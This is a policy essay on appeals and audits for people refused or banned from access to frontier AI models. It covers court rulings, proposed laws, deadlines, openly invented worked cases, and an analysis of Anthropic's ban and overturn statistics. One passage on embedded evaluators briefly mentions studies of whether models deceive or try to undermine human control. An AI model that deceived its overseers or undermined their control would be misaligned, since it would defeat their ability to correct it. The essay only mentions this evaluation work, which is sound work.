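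The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only outside group to file a brief for the government in Washington, made a serious argument for this deference. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a technology that soldiers depend on is a danger even if it never intends sabotage, and that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess that kind of prediction, but they can much more easily notice when officials call a company dangerous while trying to sign a contract with it.

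Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion by deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being called a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, likewise warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could let the government coerce its suppliers.

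The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

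### The secret framework and its approved list

The White House finished the testing framework required by Executive Order 14409 in August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access at about that time in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and there were no published criteria for joining them. In June, Representative Lori Trahan had objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" with "No law. No process. No oversight." Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, predicted that companies would spend their time seeking political favours instead of improving their products.

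De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release and that some of its methods should stay secret. She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified testing. For example, the government published the strength of encryption that needed a licence, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. She wants the AI framework to do the same, and makes several proposals about what should happen after a review begins:

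- Officials would choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release, and explain their choice in writing.
- Each review would have a maximum length. If it ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to stop it.
- The developer would learn the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials had applied, with only narrow cuts for security, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted.
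- The developer could appeal to a different government authority.
- The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

The second proposal is the riskiest, because an official who acts too slowly could accidentally allow the release of a dangerous model. But De Mooy would still let the government stop the release if it identified its authority and stated its basis. The government could no longer restrict a model indefinitely through an informal request, as it could with GPT-5.6.

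De Mooy's proposed appeal to a different authority would be a bigger change than she suggests. She calls her proposals the minimum that regulated companies get in every other field, including export controls. But an exporter's appeal goes to the head of the bureau that made the decision, and most of the usual court review is unavailable, so copying export controls would give developers much less than she is asking for.

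The appeal De Mooy proposes is also open only to developers. For organisations that want to be on the approved list, she asks for published criteria, so a water utility could at least check whether it ought to qualify. But if an official misapplied the criteria, the utility would still have to rely on OpenAI or Anthropic to complain on its behalf.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would replace informal pressure with legal powers. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion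 draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

A developer might be able to challenge the new regulator's decisions in court even if the bill didn't mention appeals. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies unless Congress exempts them, so a court could normally review whether a decision to block a model was reasonable and properly explained. An exemption like the one in the Export Control Reform Act would remove that review. Such an exemption could be only a few words long and still matter more than a whole section on appeals, so it is worth looking for first when checking the final text of these bills for appeal rights.

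Ordinary court review would help customers less. A decision to block a model affects everyone who hoped to use it, but the regulator would deal with the developer. If Congress wants customers to be able to challenge a refusal, it should give them that right explicitly, at least when officials have rejected them by name.

### An appeal against an official's objection

Suppose OpenAI proposes a fictional firm, Marlow Testing, for early access to a new model, and an official removes Marlow from the list because of a report that an employee has links to a criminal group. Under the 2026 arrangements, Marlow might learn only that OpenAI had not selected it.

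A workable appeal would start with a written decision from the government that names the office responsible and the legal power it used. If participation is voluntary and there is no such power, the official should present the objection as advice and leave the decision to OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to justify that decision in its own appeals process, and could not tell Marlow that it had no choice.

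If the objection is binding, Marlow should be able to appeal to someone outside the department that objected. The reviewer would need clearance to read the report, and a special advocate could argue Marlow's side if the source had to stay secret. The reviewer should decide afresh whether the report is about Marlow or someone with the same name, because that question calls for no special deference to intelligence officials. The government has a stronger claim to deference on how much danger a proven link would create.

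An order that covers a whole group, like Lutnick's, needs a different kind of appeal, because thousands of individual cases would not correct a rule that was too broad. One affected customer should be able to read the order and challenge it on behalf of everyone it covers. The reviewer could then consider whether a narrower order would deal with the danger. In June, for example, the government might have let already vetted defenders keep access to Mythos 5, whatever their nationality, while Anthropic fixed the weakness in Fable 5.

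## Deadlines, access during the appeal, and remedies

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June got it back after 19 days, before most of the appeals described so far would have ended. Appeals therefore need rules on how long each stage may take, what the user can do with the model in the meantime, and what the user gets if they win.

Organisations that control access to sensitive health data have had to write such rules. Like AI companies, they vet and monitor their users, and they can't recall data that someone has copied. The US government's All of Us Research Program lets approved researchers study volunteers' health records. Its Resource Access Board can penalise researchers who depart from their declared purpose, and its *Data User Appeals Policy* lets them appeal twice, the second time to the chief executive. UK Biobank holds data and samples from British volunteers, and under its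 *Access Procedures* (2022) it reconsiders research proposals it has declined.

Two other American systems are faster. HHS's *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2024) explains how patients can challenge a health plan's refusal to pay for treatment. eCFR's *Temporary denials* covers how a person can challenge an emergency order barring them from US exports.

| | Time to appeal | Time to decide | Access meanwhile |
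|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 30 days at each level | No limit, but an update every 14 days | Penalties stay in force |
| UK Biobank | 3 months | Aims for 3 months | None, because the project never had access |
| US health plans | 180 days for the internal appeal; at least 4 months for outside review | Internal: 30 days for treatment not yet given. Outside: 45 days. Urgent: 72 hours | Cover continues |
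| US emergency export bans | Any time | About 15 working days | The ban stays in force |

### How long each stage should take

An AI company could reasonably start by allowing 30 days to appeal, 7 business days for the internal answer, 30 days for outside review, and 72 hours for urgent cases.

The 30-day appeal period matches that of All of Us, which also allows extensions for good reason. Thirty days is enough for a refused applicant, who has no access until they win and can apply again if they miss the deadline. Someone who loses access should get six months, close to what health plans allow, because they may be ill when the notice arrives or it may go to an old address. Both periods should start when the person receives the reasons for the decision, since they can't write a useful appeal before that.

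Seven business days for the internal answer is much faster than research-data bodies manage. UK Biobank's access committee considers a request for reconsideration at its next quarterly meeting, so a researcher who just misses one meeting waits about three months. Seven days is still realistic for a disputed document, because Anthropic set itself the same target in October for deciding whole applications. Suspected misuse needs a longer deadline, because the monitoring staff need time to respond. The export rules give officials seven days to reply, a judge 10 working days from the filing to recommend a result, and a senior official five more to decide. An AI company should likewise allow 15 business days for cases of suspected misuse.

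Outside reviewers of health claims get 45 days, and they often have to judge whether a treatment was medically necessary. Thirty days should be enough for most access decisions if the company gives the reviewer its file on the first day. The reviewer could take the full 45 days if either side sends new evidence late.

The 72-hour limit comes from the health rules, where it is a maximum and sicker patients can get an answer sooner. A patient qualifies for it if waiting could seriously endanger their life or health, or if a doctor who knows the case says the delay would cause severe pain. They can appeal by phone and start the internal appeal and the outside review at the same time. The equivalent for an AI model would be an attack in progress, or a flaw in a hospital's systems that criminals are already exploiting. The hospital should confirm the emergency, as the doctor does, because otherwise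 applicants would describe routine cases as urgent.

At these limits, an ordinary appeal that goes to outside review takes about 40 days. If defenders have a six-month head start on attackers, the appeal uses up more than a fifth of it.

### What happens when time runs out

In February 2026, Hans De Geetere and his company in Belgium appealed against an emergency export ban. The judge had 10 working days to respond. But the office handling the case had no funding until the end of April, and the judge counted the 10 days from 6 May, when he received the file. He issued his recommendation on 14 May, within the deadline by his count but three months after the appeal arrived (Federal Register, *In the Matter of*, 2026).

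An AI company's deadline for deciding an appeal should run from the day the appeal arrives. If the company misses it, the user should be able to go straight to outside review, as patients can under the health rules when a plan breaks the rules for internal appeals. This is better than treating silence as a refusal, which would reward delay, or as approval, which could let an attacker in. The health rules make an exception for minor, harmless lapses that the plan had good cause for and that aren't part of a pattern. If the outside reviewer is late, a second reviewer should take over the file, because the delay is not evidence of whether the user is safe.

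Suspensions need a time limit of their own. An emergency export ban lapses after at most 180 days unless officials show that it is still necessary. Thirty days is long enough for a suspension of access to an AI model, and someone other than the person who imposed it should decide whether to renew it. If nobody renews it, access should resume automatically for an ordinary account. Automatic renewal of access to attack tools would be too risky, so those cases should go directly to the outside reviewer.

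### Keeping, losing or limiting access

Health plans keep paying during an appeal, while the All of Us research programme keeps its penalties in place and can also block or monitor the researcher. The difference makes sense because a health plan that turns out to be right has lost only money, while All of Us can't get its volunteers' records back once they have been exposed.

Access to an AI model is somewhere in between. The company can't undo an attack, but it can watch each request and stop the next one. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a customer is passing access to someone else. Suspending the customer then does more good than harm only if a day of misuse is more than 19 times as bad as a day of wrongful lockout (95 ÷ 5). That is plausible for a tool for attacking power grids, but much less so for an ordinary chatbot account.

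Limited access during an appeal can avoid the choice between full access and none. The user might drop to a defensive tier, work only on one named system or have a member of staff read their requests. The company has to build these controls before it needs them, as UK Biobank discovered. In April 2026 it found its volunteers' data, with names removed, on sale on a Chinese marketplace. It believes nobody bought any. According to UK Biobank (2026), one seller was a postgraduate who had used a registered colleague's login, and a temporary employee at another hospital had gained access the same way. UK Biobank banned the institutions involved. But it had no system for checking what researchers took out of its online platform, so it closed the platform to everyone until it could set one up. The platform was still closed in June.

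A new applicant has nothing to suspend and should keep whatever access they had before. A banned user should at least be able to download their own conversations and files, unless those are dangerous.

### What the user gets for winning

The obvious remedy is to grant access, or to make a new decision if the reviewer sends the case back. A new decision needs its own deadline, and five business days is enough, since the export rules allow the senior official no more than that.

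Restored access should include whatever the user had stored. EU rules for online marketplaces, published on EUR-Lex, require a marketplace that reverses a suspension to reinstate the seller without undue delay and restore access to their earlier data. These rules cover businesses that sell to consumers through a platform, so they wouldn't help most users of Claude or ChatGPT. LexisNexis' *EU P2B Regulation* notes that the European Commission proposed repealing them in November 2025.

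Refunding a subscription for the days a user was wrongly locked out is cheap and easy to calculate. If access runs for a fixed term, the company should add the lost days to the end. The NIH, the US medical research agency, grants access to genetic data for a year at a time. On similar terms, a six-month appeal could otherwise use up half the user's access period.

Compensation for lost work is harder to justify. A tester may lose a €20,000 contract because of a wrong refusal. But if the company had to pay for every such loss, its staff would have a reason to admit doubtful applicants, since the harm from a wrong approval would fall mostly on other people. The company should therefore owe compensation only when it breaks its own procedure, for example by ignoring a document or missing a deadline.

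The company also needs to correct the record, or the refusal may count against the user the next time they apply. If the mistake came from a faulty rule or program, the company should recheck everyone it refused for the same reason, including those who never appealed.

### A researcher refused by a faulty identity check

Face-matching software turns away some honest people even when it works as intended. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard for identity checks in government services, allows it to reject up to 1 in 100 genuine applicants. The standard therefore requires an easy way to correct failed checks. It also requires a person to review the case before someone is refused because their face resembles another user's, since the two might be twins.

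Aoife Brennan is an invented self-employed security researcher in Cork. Her passport photo is nine years old.

**Day 0, Monday.** She applies for a defensive tier. Software can't match her selfie to her passport, so it rejects her application. The notice says that the passport looks genuine but the face match failed, she meets every other requirement, and she has 30 days to appeal.

On Wednesday, day 2, she appeals. She sends her driving licence, which has a newer photo, and links to flaws she has reported under her own name. In the form's field for when she needs access, she writes that she has a client starting in three weeks.

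**Day 3, Thursday.** The reviewer opens the file, which contains the images, the match score, the score needed to pass and her new documents. The reviewer thinks the passport is hers, but an impostor could forge a licence or fake a video call. The NIST standard lets people start a check online and finish it in person, using a code that links the two, so the reviewer sends her a code to take to a notary.

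**Day 7, Monday.** The notary compares her with her passport and confirms the match.

**Day 8, Tuesday.** The reviewer reverses the refusal, and the applicant has access that afternoon. The company marks the failed match as an error and tells the software supplier about the problem with old photos.

This might take 1¾ hours of staff time: 30 minutes to read the file, 15 to arrange the notary, 15 to check the result, 30 to write the decision and 15 to report the fault. The hours in both cases are assumptions. The company should also pay the notary, because its software caused the problem.

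If the company hadn't answered by the end of day 11, the file would have gone to the outside reviewer, with a decision due by day 41, more than two weeks after the start of her client's job.

### A company suspected of passing on access

Corvane, also invented, tests the control systems of water utilities and has 25 users approved for an attack tier. One Monday, monitoring software shows a single Corvane account signing in from Lyon and Manila within 40 minutes and sending 6,000 requests.

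| Day | What happens | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The AI company suspends the attack tier for all of Corvane but leaves it a defensive tier. Corvane phones the urgent line that afternoon. | 3 |
| 2 (Wednesday) | The urgent reviewer lets two testers finish one job under supervision. | 16 |
| 3 (Thursday) | Corvane sends an incident report and its full appeal. | 1 |
| 10 (Thursday) | The monitoring team replies. | 8 |
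| 22 (Tuesday) | The internal reviewer upholds the suspension. | 16 |
| 23 (Wednesday) | Corvane asks for outside review and the company hands over its file. | 4 |
| 28 (Monday) | An executive outside the monitoring team renews the suspension, with written reasons. | 2 |
| 45 (Thursday) | The outside reviewer sends the case back with binding findings. | 36 |
| 50 (Tuesday) | The company makes a new decision. | 6 |

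The notice gives the two cities, the times and the number of requests, and cites the rule that only approved users may sign in. It says that the suspension will end after 30 days unless someone renews it, and explains how to appeal.

Corvane's call is urgent because it is testing a utility where criminals are already using a flaw. The utility's head of security confirms this when the reviewer rings a number the AI company found for itself. The reviewer must decide whether two named testers can safely work on this one system, using new security keys, while a member of staff reads their requests. The reviewer doesn't yet need to know whether Corvane has passed on access.

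Corvane has three business days to submit its report, the same limit the NIH gives researchers to report a data incident in writing. In the report, Corvane explains that an employee lent his login to a contractor in Manila who was helping with a client's code. The file now holds the sign-in records, the contractor's agreement, the client's contract and the 6,000 requests.

The internal reviewer asks whether anyone outside the approved group used the account. Someone clearly did, so the reviewer upholds the suspension. The outside reviewer asks what the contractor did with the access, which is a more useful question. Corvane has five business days to add evidence, as patients do in outside reviews of health claims, and submits the contractor's laptop. An expert finds that all but 200 of the requests concern the client's code and that the rest are failed attempts at the same work. The expert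 finds no sign that anyone else received the answers, but can't rule it out completely. The reviewer therefore decides what happened and leaves the AI company to judge the remaining risk.

The company restores 24 users' access to the tier and excludes the employee who shared his login for six months. It changes Corvane's record from "suspected diversion" to "shared login", which will matter in Corvane's future applications. Corvane gets a refund for days 22 to 50 because the internal reviewer had the requests and the client's contract but never compared them. It gets no refund for the first three weeks because it did break the rule.

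The whole case takes 92 hours, about 50 times as many as Brennan's. The outside reviewer and the expert spend 36 of those hours. Better questions in the internal appeal could have saved most of those 36 hours and four weeks of Corvane's time.

### Common failures

Some appeals are decided too late for access to be useful. Without the urgent route, Corvane's utility would have waited seven weeks while criminals used the flaw. Most users won't have an emergency, but many will have a date after which winning is pointless, such as the start of Brennan's job. Where possible, reviewers should take the cases with the earliest dates first. If the company has replaced the model by the time the user wins, the user should get the same level of access to the new model.

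Repeat filings take up reviewers' time and let an attacker test one story after another. UK Biobank won't accept the same proposal for 12 months after an unsuccessful reconsideration, unless its committee has said which changes would make it acceptable. Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Disclosure of Information for Research Purposes) Regulations 2010* (2010) are stricter and entitle a researcher who is refused fertility-treatment data to only one review. A year is too long to shut out a security tester, so an AI company might refuse to reconsider the same evidence for three months but accept new evidence at any time.

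A user who wins an appeal may still get nothing back. De Geetere's ban had expired three years before he appealed, and the Commerce Department dismissed the case because there was no longer an order to cancel. He had also asked for a public correction, the removal of the ban from official records and his legal costs. The judge said he couldn't have ordered any of these even if the ban had been wrong and still in force. By then De Geetere was also on a separate export blacklist, which the appeal couldn't affect.

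An AI user could end up in a similar position if the company deletes their files during the appeal, or if the monitoring software flags the same work again soon afterward. The company should keep the files until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over, and record the reviewer's finding where the monitoring staff will see it. A week after restoring access, someone should check that the user can still sign in.

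## Measuring whether the appeals work

To tell whether its appeals process works, a gatekeeper needs to know how many of its decisions are wrong and how many of those errors the process corrects. It can't learn either from the number of appeals, because most banned users never file one.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of account bans, appeals and overturned bans. The overturn rate is the share of appeals in which the company changed its decision. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gave the totals for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave those for early 2025. The later totals come from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its July edition.

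| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

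In early 2026 the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate more than tripled, while the share of bans that users appealed barely changed.

The rows may not be fully comparable. In 2025 Anthropic described the figures as bans for breaking its usage policy. Since January 2026 its description has also covered breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. That change came before the jump in bans, so it can't explain the jump by itself.

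### Why an overturn rate can rise

At the previous half-year's rate, the 398,000 appeals in early 2026 would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000.

Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. A single faulty rule could account for the entire increase in overturned bans if it wrongly banned about 30,000 people who all appealed and won. The company could check by sorting the overturned bans by date and by the rule that triggered them, since one rule's mistakes would cluster.

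A rise in the share of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic's bans have become less accurate, or that its reviewers have become better at finding mistakes or more lenient. Anthropic could test this by giving today's reviewers a random set of appeals that it rejected in 2025, without showing them the original decisions. If they restored many of those accounts, the reviewing would have changed, and the bans might be no worse than before. A separate team would still have to judge whether the extra restorations were right.

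The overturn rate may also change because a different mix of people is appealing. A programmer locked out of a paid account has far more reason to dispute a ban than someone who runs a thousand fake accounts. If a larger share of appeals comes from people like the programmer, the rate will rise even if nothing else has changed.

The success rate also depends on which appeals the company counts. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, a table covering its social network Tumblr, lists 161 appeals, of which 159 were invalid and two failed. Two valid appeals are too few to show whether the process is harsh, though a success rate of 0 out of 161 makes it look that way. Anthropic doesn't separate out invalid or undecided appeals. If half of its 398,000 appeals were invalid, 21% of the valid ones would have succeeded. If all were valid but 100,000 were still undecided at the end of June, the success rate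 among decided appeals would have been 14%.

Comparisons with other companies have the same problem. Online platforms in the EU overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Many of those were decisions to remove or demote a post, which a reviewer can usually assess by looking at the post.

### Why the totals don't show how many bans were wrong

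The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), called the appeals practically ornamental because about nine in ten failed in Anthropic's 2026 figures. It assumed that most of the people appealing were heavy users who relied on Claude for work, but those figures don't show who appealed, and fraudsters can appeal too.

Very good reviewers and very bad ones could both have produced Anthropic's 10.6%, as these invented figures show:

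| Illustrative case, with 398,000 appeals | Careful reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Appellants who were wrongly banned | 12% | 50% |
| Share of the wrongly banned who get their accounts back | 85% | 20% |
| Share of the rightly banned who get their accounts back | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Overturn rate | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrongly banned appellants still locked out | About 7,000 | About 159,000 |

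Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of its bans in early 2026 (the last column of its figures), but the share that were wrong could be higher because users never appealed about 11 million of them. Some of those users knew they had broken the rules. Others may have opened a new account, switched to another company's model or not known that they could appeal. There may be no mistakes among these 11 million bans, but if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones turned out to be, more than a million were mistakes.

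### Auditing bans that nobody appealed

The missing measurement is an audit of bans that nobody appealed. The company would pick 1,000 of these bans at random and have experienced reviewers decide each case from scratch.

If, for example, 20 of the 1,000 sampled bans turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%. The company should also give a margin of error, because chance affects which bans end up in the sample. The Wilson method, which works well for rare events, gives a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Across 11 million bans, a 2% error rate would mean about 220,000 wrong ones, with an interval of about 140,000 to 340,000.

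A second sample, from the 356,000 unsuccessful appeals, would complete the estimate. If 5% of those bans were wrong, that would add about 18,000. Adding the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed, assuming it was right to reverse them, would bring the total to about 280,000 wrong bans, of which appeals had corrected 15%. This share is a much better measure of whether appeals work than the overturn rate, because it includes people who never appealed.

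The auditors will also make mistakes, which matter more when wrong bans are rare. If they misjudge just 1% of the correct bans, they will count about 10 correct bans as wrong, which could be half of the 20. A second reviewer should check every ban that the first reviewer marks as wrong, along with some of those marked as right. Using Claude to reread the files would be cheap but risky, because Anthropic detects violations with specially prompted or trained versions of Claude, and the audit could repeat their errors.

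Some files won't show whether a ban was wrong. For example, a chat log won't include a security tester's contract with a client. The auditors should write to users whose cases are unclear and offer to restore their accounts if the ban was wrong. They should report unresolved cases separately. If a sample of 1,000 bans included 20 wrong ones and 50 unresolved ones, the share of wrong bans could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, before allowing for sampling error.

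A single average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 10 million of the bans were on mass-produced fake accounts and 0.5% of those were wrong, while the other million were on ordinary users and 17% of those were wrong. That is 50,000 mistakes plus 170,000, so the average is still 2%. The company should sample each type of ban separately, then weight the results by the number of bans of each type.

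Reading 1,000 files would take 250 hours, assuming 15 minutes per file. By comparison, handling 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working full time for half a year.

### Auditing refused applications

A company can audit refusals to admit people to a restricted tier in the same way, but these are harder to judge because a refusal is partly a forecast of what the applicant would do. The auditors should therefore ask whether the applicant met the published requirements at the time of the decision, and whether the evidence justified any doubts. They may need to call an employer or look up a certificate, as the original staff should have done.

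There are far fewer applications than bans, so the margins of error are wider. If 10 of 200 sampled refusals were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9%. If a tier has only a few dozen refusals a year, the company should reread all of them.

OpenAI already has some cases worth rereading: those of users who lost Daybreak Blue in the August failure and then failed the new check. Unless OpenAI's requirements or the users' circumstances had changed in between, either the original decision to give them access or the result of the new check must have been wrong.

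The auditors could read a random sample of individual blocked requests, along with the surrounding conversations. None of these audits would count people who never applied because they thought they would fail. A survey of security workers might give a rough idea of how many such people there are.

### Counting attackers who win an appeal

An appeals process that restores more legitimate users may also let in more attackers, so the company has to count the appeals it wrongly granted too. It could follow everyone admitted on appeal for a year, record what share it finds misusing the model, and compare that with the share among users it admitted the first time. It needs to monitor both groups in the same way, because closer monitoring of people who appealed would turn up more misuse among them even if they behaved no worse.

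If a company admits 320 people on appeal and catches none of them misusing the model, it can't conclude that its reviewers kept every attacker out. The true rate of misuse could still be about 1%, or three people. Appeals in the earlier worked example let in about that many attackers, so a company in that position might see no misuse at all. Clever attackers may also go undetected.

The company can also test its appeal process with invented attackers, alongside the innocent test cases suggested earlier. Security staff would prepare false identities and cover stories, let the first check refuse them, and appeal. The company would cancel any approvals before anyone could use the access. If 2 of 50 attackers got through, the estimated rate of wrongful approval would be 4%, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. The innocent cases are still needed because reviewers could otherwise pass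 the test by refusing everyone.

### What a gatekeeper should publish

Anthropic's totals leave out its Cyber Verification Program and don't separate bans by reason, country or type of user. A fuller report would contain:

- counts of bans, suspensions, refused applications and withdrawn grants, with the reason for each and whether software decided alone
- the number of appeals that were invalid, withdrawn, undecided, rejected or successful, grouped by when the user filed them
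- the median time to answer an appeal, and the time within which 90% of users had an answer
- results by country and by type of user, such as free, paying, independent researcher or organisation
- the size and results of each audit, with the margin of error
- the number of users admitted on appeal whom the company later removed for misuse
- the rules and software it changed because of appeals.

Results by country could reveal a fault like the one that repeatedly rejected an Estonian residence permit. If Estonian residents won their appeals five times as often as other users, the identity check would be the first thing to examine. Results by type of user would show whether a company treats its paying customers differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a share sale, estimated that customers who broke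 its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned that restricting them could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to be lenient with them.

Very small groups need protection from being identified in published figures. If only three firms in a country test power grids, reporting that an appeal by one of them failed could reveal which firm it was. The company could combine small groups in its public figures and give the full figures to an auditor.

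Online platforms already report much of this routinely. The EU's reporting template includes figures by content category, member state and month, and the number of internal appeals upheld or reversed, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Automattic also reports the median number of hours it takes to answer an appeal.

These rules leave gaps for AI models. Anthropic's EU report covers only part of Claude.ai. Anthropic has also calculated that it has well under the 45 million monthly EU users at which the Digital Services Act's heavier duties can apply. Google reports twice a year on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but its report for the first half of 2025 did not list its AI model Gemini as a covered service. Anthropic's worldwide ban totals therefore give outsiders information about bans from an AI service that Google's EU report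 does not, but they lack most of the detail that Google must provide for YouTube.

### Who could check the figures

A company that audits itself has the same conflict of interest as one that hears its own appeals. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators might seem suited to auditing refusals because they already have access to internal systems.

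Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this access in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. If Anthropic promised to answer appeals within seven days and counted that as a safety commitment, an evaluator could check whether it kept the promise.

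Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work. METR will publish assessments of risk, which might cover a hospital being wrongly refused access but wouldn't obviously cover a programmer being wrongly banned.

METR's publishing terms with Anthropic would probably suit an audit of refusals. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can remove information in a few categories, including customer data. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified. An auditor would need to read customers' conversations but would not need to publish any of them, because a count such as "20 of 1,000" identifies nobody.

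*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That reason would hardly apply to an error rate for bans, though it might apply to a description of how Anthropic detects attackers.

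The consulting firm Accenture's remit comes closer. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its work includes testing the models' safeguards. That could reasonably cover how often a safety classifier blocks harmless requests as well as how often it misses dangerous ones. It is much harder to read it as covering an applicant whose certificate was in the wrong surname.

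OpenAI's evaluators have narrower jobs, which all concern how models behave and don't include decisions about who may use them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and plans to test its monitoring. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for problems such as deception.

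Even with a wider remit, the evaluators might struggle to find out how OpenAI makes access decisions. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more staff. An auditor of refusals would need to talk to staff, because a case file won't show whether reviewers are afraid to overrule the software.

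Gyges objects more broadly that METR has too few people, has social ties to Anthropic's staff and can work there only as long as Anthropic allows it. The social ties matter less when the task is to reread a random sample, since a second auditor can reread the same files. The power to end the arrangement is a serious problem, because a company could use it after one embarrassing result. METR's staff are also experts in models, not in checking passports or contracts for security tests. An accountancy firm working with experienced security testers would suit the task better, under a contract that the AI company couldn't end early.

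The auditor could borrow a method from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer. Anthropic might claim, for example, that fewer than 3% of its unappealed bans are wrong. The illustrative audit could not confirm this, because its interval reaches 3.1%. If the auditor read 4,000 files and found 80 wrong bans, the estimate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to between 1.6% and 2.5%, which would support the claim.

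The auditor should draw the sample, and only after the company has handed over a complete list of its decisions. Otherwise staff could correct the doubtful cases first or leave them off the list. Another term worth copying from Transluce's agreement is that Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If a company let an auditor see its bans but not its refused applications, refused applicants would at least know that the auditor had not checked the refusals.
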